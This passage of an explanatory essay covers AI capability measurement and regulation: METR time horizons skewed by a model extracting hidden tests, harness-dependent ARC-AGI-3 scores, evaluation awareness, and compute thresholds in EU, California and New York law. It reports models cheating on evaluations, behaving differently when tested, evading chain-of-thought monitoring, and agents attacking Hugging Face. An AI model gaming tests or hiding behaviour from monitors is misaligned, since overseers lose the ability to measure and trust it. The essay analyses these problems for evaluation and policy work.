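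Someone measuring capability wants to know whether the agent could have solved the task without the shortcut, and none of these rules can determine that from a cheating run. Counting the run as a failure underrates an agent that could have done the work, while counting it as a success overrates one that couldn't. Discarding cheating runs can also overrate an agent, because it may cheat mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

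The calculation assumes that success depends on the task's length and the agent's skill. For Sol, it also depended on what the agent had worked out about the scorer, the program that judged its output. Running more trials would not remove this dependence. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them could change a model's horizon without changing its skill.

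An agent that extracts the hidden tests is an example of adversarial Goodhart, the failure that Gao and colleagues said their own models were too weak to exhibit. The agent deliberately looks for the scorer's mistakes, whereas best-of-n sampling can only happen upon an answer that the scorer overrates. An agent that aims to pass the test may do this even if it has no hostility toward the people running it.

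METR doesn't present the horizon as a measure of danger, and its usual scoring rule makes it awkward to read as one. Each exploit that METR detects counts as a failure, so it can only lower the agent's horizon. Extracting hidden source code takes some of the same skills as breaking into a computer system, yet an agent caught doing it gets a lower score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6. Yet METR detected more cheating in Sol. The comparison isn't a clean counterexample, because both horizons have wide intervals and nobody has measured how much harm either model would do.

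METR based its conclusions about Sol on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the horizon. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### The same model with two sets of tools

A score can change just as much without any cheating. To take a test like ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it each new situation, carries out its chosen actions and controls what information it keeps between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in one harness and 99.9% in another.

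ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
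|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness, though not a consistent one, since Astra scores higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. In the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

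ARC Prize treats both scores as legitimate. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. It is a mistake to compare one model's Standard score with another's Provider Adapter score. According to TNW, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

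Some of that gap between harnesses was already visible in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's engineers let it retain its reasoning and compress long conversations.

The most relevant harness for estimating danger is the best one that anybody could realistically connect to the model. A regulator who saw only Astra's Standard score would have underestimated the model, and a later harness might improve on today's best. Models can also build some of their own tools, so a list of the tools a model starts with can understate what it will have later. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find paths through a maze game and then added others to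 handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the restricted environment, so this was ordinary problem-solving.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is probably in a test. Researchers often measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and counting mentions of being tested. They can also ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, or look for signals inside the model that distinguish the two.

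In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. This rate measures only what the model wrote, so the rise could mean that the model recognised more tests or that it wrote about them more often. A model that recognises 40% of tests and mentions half of those would have the same measured rate as one that recognises 20% and always mentions them.

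Later models have continued to show evaluation awareness. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. In a November 2026 safety report, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the report, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without writing it down. These observations come from different models and tests, so they don't extend the 2025 figures into a single trend. OpenAI also found the newer model better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, so counts based on written reasoning are less reliable.

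Models that recognise a test can behave better or worse during it, so recognition alone doesn't show what a model is trying to do. The 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that awareness of being tested made models less likely to break rules covertly, so good behaviour in a test may overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. Sol reasoned about its environment too, but it often exploited what it found. A model may also recognise a test for innocent reasons, since many tests are artificial and models learn from text that describes them.

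Cheating isn't evidence that an agent wants to harm anyone. METR concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked. An agent with that aim can still do real damage to outsiders, particularly if it has the skills and access to pursue the aim beyond the test.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

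Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that a model doesn't cheat, a 30% chance that it cheats openly and a 10% chance that it cheats and conceals it perfectly. If a test then finds no cheating, that rules out open cheating. The overall probability of cheating falls from 40% to about 14%, but the probability of concealed cheating rises from 10% to the same 14%, so all of the remaining risk is of a kind the test can't find.

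### The case for keeping the time horizon

METR keeps some tasks private and runs open models on them only through providers that promise not to retain the data. This makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. Private tasks gave less protection against Sol, which found hidden material during the test.

METR also searches for suspicious runs by hand, by keyword and with language models, and several people review the runs it flags. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. Such reviews depend on how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. METR credits OpenAI with not training Sol against its chain of thought, since such training could have taught the model to conceal its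 intentions.

Publishing several values was probably the most useful response to Sol, because someone who saw only the 11.3-hour figure could easily have missed how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

The strongest argument for the horizon is that its trend is much more stable than any one model's value. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. Because METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, making every human time too short by the same factor shifts the whole line without changing its slope. An error has to grow or shrink over time to change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error, which would arise if METR's harder tasks attracted stronger people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter.

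Cheating could be another, if newer models do more of it. With a doubling time of four months, the difference between Sol's horizons of 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress. One unusual model has little effect on a trend based on many models, but a series of unusual models might shift it.

A steady trend also doesn't mean that tasks get harder at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. For AI models, difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose fairly steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The number of doublings between a danger threshold at 30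 minutes and one at 5 hours wouldn't show how much the two thresholds differ.

METR has since broadened its methods. In September 2026, it assessed how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). The five tasks included a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. METR stated that it did not assess the model's alignment.

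*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November, presents METR's newest measurements, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's new suite includes much longer tasks, which should reduce the ceiling problem that made Opus 4.6 so hard to measure.

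METR has also tested models on work that a program can't easily check. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Using human judges makes one kind of cheating harder, because there is no hidden test program to find, but models could still learn to produce work that merely impresses the judges.

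Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that agents can do in practice. He relies partly on workplace data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that agents succeeded without help on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. These tasks are much shorter than a working week.

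Some of the difference may come from how people estimate the times. METR's times are for people new to a project, who need longer than someone familiar with it, while OpenAI's are presumably closer to what its own researchers would need. But the kind of work also matters a lot in OpenAI's data. Agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a gap of 11 percentage points. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, a gap of 54 points.

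## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model, to decide which AI models are subject to extra legal requirements. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas METR can measure a time horizon only after a developer has built an agent. Cheating by the agent can also make a time-horizon result almost meaningless, but nothing a model does in a test can change its training compute.

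Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. An Nvidia A100 chip, for example, can perform 312 trillion of these a second (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). One chip running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

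$$C \approx 6PD$$

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how its parameters should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

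$$6 \times (3.8\times10^{9}) \times (3.3\times10^{12}) \approx 7.5\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Another of the Commission's models has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the first, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than was used to train the first model.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

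### What the three laws require

The main training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP, which a model with 100 billion parameters would reach after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, keeps this figure. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, so a notification may be due before training has finished. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

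The provider can contest the presumption, but it must prove that its model isn't among the most advanced, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies that modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

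California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Both laws cover only foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed to produce general outputs and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the California total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's total also includes both under the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

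| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Kind of model | General-purpose | Foundation model | Foundation model |
| Duties above the figure | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Transparency report and incident reports, with more duties for large developers | Transparency report and incident reports, with more duties for large developers |
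| What can bring in a model below the figure | Designation by the Commission | Nothing in the definition | Nothing in the definition |
| What can let out a model above it | Lack of generality, or a successful challenge | Lack of generality | Lack of generality, or academic research at a New York university |

In both California and New York, a developer of a frontier model counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In California, large developers have to publish a safety framework, update it every year and report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025). New York imposes similar duties and can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

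An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The change makes it easier for a company to comply in both states, but revenue is an even worse measure of danger than compute. Two companies could train identical models and have different duties because one sells more of something else. A start-up with a model far above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue would have the lighter duties.

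Revenue is more useful for judging who can afford the paperwork. Both states apply it only after the compute test, so a large retailer that has never trained a frontier model isn't covered. The federal government may override both laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that President Trump's policy framework calls for preempting state laws that regulate AI development.

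### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to find models that deserve a closer look. They think evaluators should then test those models to decide which safeguards each one needs, rather than basing that decision on compute.

Much of the case for compute thresholds is practical. Developers plan expensive training runs in advance, so a regulator can learn about a model before it is finished. Some precautions can then start early, such as securing the developer's computers before there is a model to steal. Calculating training compute also takes almost no work, while a serious evaluation of dangerous capabilities takes experts and a finished model.

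Training compute is also hard to disguise. A developer could stay below a benchmark threshold by lowering its model's score on that benchmark without making the model much less capable, but if it cut training compute without changing its methods, it would usually get a weaker model. Companies that rent out chips can help check how much compute a developer used without seeing the model's design or training data.

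Heim and Koessler also see the link between compute and cost as an advantage of compute thresholds. They estimated in 2024 that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts most academics and small companies.

The link between compute and danger is much weaker. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these relationships is perfect. In a simple linear model where each step depends only on the one before it, three correlations of 0.9 give a correlation between compute and risk of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Compute then explains about 53% of the variation in risk. With correlations of 0.8, it explains only about 26%.

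Training compute can be a useful filter even if it is only loosely related to danger. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 9 of those 10 are among the 20 models with the most training compute. A regulator that evaluated only those 20 would find 90% of the dangerous models by testing 2% of all models. The other 11 would be harmless, so selecting them is tolerable if the main consequence is an evaluation but would be a poor result if they were banned.

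Later work has mostly kept this defence but narrowed it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission that Heim co-wrote, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of trying to track a fixed level of capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) still finds compute useful for initial screening but points out that it does nothing to govern a model after training.

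### Why the link to capability has weakened

In 2024, Sara Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted", in a paper quoted by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. They have a point, since a threshold that only triggers an evaluation doesn't have to measure risk accurately. But even that kind of threshold works less well if the relationship between compute and risk changes quickly. In the example, nine of the ten dangerous models are in the top 20. If four of those nine dropped out of the top 20, the regulator would find only five of the ten.

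Better algorithms are one reason to expect a fixed compute threshold to miss some dangerous models. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability halves every year. If a developer needs 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, it will need 5 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission could lower that threshold in response, but it isn't obvious that it should. Heim and Koessler note that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more small developers, which is a reason to raise it.

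A threshold that follows the most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues suggest, avoids the need to predict these trends. The Commission already treats "high-impact capabilities" as a moving level. But a model can then leave the regulated group without becoming any less capable. If a model can help someone build a weapon in 2026, it can probably still do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the frontier. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks, and suggests that new legislation may be needed then.

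Fine-tuning can improve a model a lot while adding little to its compute total, so counting it, as all three laws do, hardly helps. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, although fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main run. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the main run and another 1% on fine-tuning. The total is about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, but the model could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

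Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the training-compute count because it used so little. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly changes a deployed model's parameters. They also report that the correlation between capability and the compute used in the main training run has weakened, as developers rely more on synthetic data and on letting models reason for longer.

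A newer, more capable model doesn't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though OpenAI hadn't published the totals. If the estimate is right, ranking the two models by compute puts the weaker one first. A compute threshold would cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one only if it fell between their totals.

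*Beyond Training* compares existing training-compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute, the compute spent when people use a model. This boundary produces odd results with best-of-n sampling. If a developer generates 100 private answers and trains its model on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, but it counts none when a user generates 100 answers from the finished model and keeps the best one. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores varied widely across levels of reasoning effort, although its training compute was the same at every level.

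*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) therefore argues that measures of a model's performance should include inference. Such measures would probably track performance better, but they would lose much of what makes training compute practical. Nobody knows before release how much computation people will use on a problem. Two people can also use very different amounts with the same model, so the total would depend on how the model is used as well as on the model itself.

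Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, creates another gap. The Commission counts the compute needed to generate private training data but not the compute that trained the larger model. In an invented case, a developer trains a large model with 500 billion parameters using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then makes a smaller one from it:

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Counts toward the smaller model? |
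|---|---|---|
| Train the large model | 5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Generate 1 trillion tokens with it | 1 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Train a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including these | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

The smaller model's total is 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, even if it acquires much of the larger model's ability. The Commission could still designate it. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the amended definition lists only fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications".

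These gaps don't necessarily let a company escape regulation. In the example, the large model is above the EU threshold, so a developer that placed it on the market would already have duties for it. The gaps are more serious when someone else distils the large model, or when that model never leaves the company.

### Applying the thresholds to an ad ranker and a trading program

An ad ranker that trains continuously can accumulate a great deal of training compute without becoming larger or more capable. Suppose one uses 10¹² operations to learn from each example and receives 10 billion examples a day. It uses 10²² FLOP a day, so it passes 10²³ after ten days and reaches 10²⁵ in less than three years. Its total compute partly measures how long it has been running.

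The ranker would still fall outside all three laws because its outputs and tasks are too limited. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose only if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images from text or video from text. The ranker outputs only probabilities, so it wouldn't qualify. The closest examples in the Commission's guidelines are models for chess or weather, which stay out of scope at 10²⁴ FLOP if they can do only a narrow set of tasks. The California and New York laws would exclude the ranker because they require generality of output and adaptability to many tasks.

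A model's generality can override the compute threshold even when the model produces language. The Commission gives the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. It meets both the compute and output criteria but isn't general-purpose, because it can do only transcription well. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

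Specialised trading and pricing programs would fail the same tests of generality, and many would also fall far below the compute thresholds. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs learned by updating one entry in a table each round. At a generous 100 operations per update, 500,000 rounds take 5 × 10⁷ operations, and the EU threshold is about 200 quadrillion times higher. The programs still learned to keep prices high. Knight Capital's order router was not trained, so its training compute was zero, yet it lost the firm more than $460 million.

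If a shop sets its prices with an agent built on a large language model, the model may be above the threshold. The compute-based duties then fall on the model's developer, whatever customers use the model for. The RAISE Act also defines damage narrowly. One of its tests for catastrophic risk is more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count, so an AI system could crash the stock market without meeting that test.

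Lawmakers therefore use compute to compare models only after other tests have selected models of broadly the same kind. None of the three laws treats a ranker at 10²⁵ FLOP as equal to a language model at 10²⁵ FLOP, so their use of compute doesn't support the idea of one scale for all optimizers. The programs these laws leave out aren't necessarily safe, and other rules cover them, such as the SEC's requirement that brokers have controls to prevent erroneous orders.

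### Developers' thresholds for separate domains

The RAISE Act requires large developers to set and assess their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It doesn't define a dangerous level of capability for the models above its compute figure. OpenAI and Anthropic already set and assess separate thresholds for different kinds of harm.

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The same month, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Both companies based these judgments on what the models could do, so fine-tuning or better tools can push a model past a threshold even when its training compute barely changes.

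The two findings don't show which model is more dangerous. Hacking and weapons design are different skills, and each company wrote its own definitions and ran its own tests. Even if both used the same definitions, someone would still have to decide how much a step in cybersecurity counts compared with a step in biology. The companies can choose safeguards without making that comparison, but they need to know which capability to restrict, and a total score wouldn't show that. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, a safeguard that suits hacking risks but would do little about advice on weapons.

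Capability thresholds also have weaknesses. Evaluators can't apply them until there is a model to test, and the model may detect the test or perform much better with different tools. A developer that sets its own threshold has an incentive to set it high or to interpret borderline results generously. Training compute is a much worse guide to what a model can do, but it leaves less room for such discretion, so there is good reason to use both.

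### Acting when a system crosses any one line

Separate thresholds can produce a single decision without a total score. Give each property i a rating rᵢ and a threshold tᵢ, and require action if

$$r_i \ge t_i \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

The rule requires no weights, and relabelling the levels of a rating doesn't change the result as long as the threshold is relabelled to match. The rule is also always consistent with dominance, meaning that if one system crosses a line, any system that rates at least as high on every property crosses it too. However, the rule only sorts systems into those that need action and those that don't, and can't rank the systems within either group.

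Under an any-one-line rule, crossing a single line is enough, so a low rating in one area can't make up for a high rating in another. The EU classification partly works this way, since a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk group through its compute or through designation. The American laws instead require every condition to hold, so a developer avoids the heavier duties by staying below either the compute figure or the revenue figure, however far it exceeds the other.

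But the rule can miss danger from several moderate abilities combined. Suppose an attack succeeds only if an agent finds a way into a network, avoids detection and works for days without help. If the three steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

| | Finds a way in | Avoids detection | Works without help | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
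| System B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 34% |

With a threshold of 80% on each ability, the rule flags system A and passes system B, even though B is about 38 times as likely to succeed. Lowering every threshold to 60% would catch both, but also systems that are good at one step and useless at the others. Adding more thresholds also increases false alarms. If each of ten tests wrongly flags a harmless system 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 40% of harmless systems will be flagged at least once.

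Evaluators could set extra thresholds for combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five properties have 26 combinations of two or more, and ten have 1,013. It is usually more practical to choose a few harmful outcomes and test whether a system can achieve them from start to finish. Such a test would show that System B can't carry out this attack, but System B might be able to carry out another that nobody thought to test.

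Dangerous combinations of abilities can also involve more than one system. If one agent is good at finding weaknesses and another at avoiding detection, an attacker can use both. An evaluator who tests them separately might find that neither can complete the attack, just as testing any single trading program would not have revealed the risk of the flash crash.
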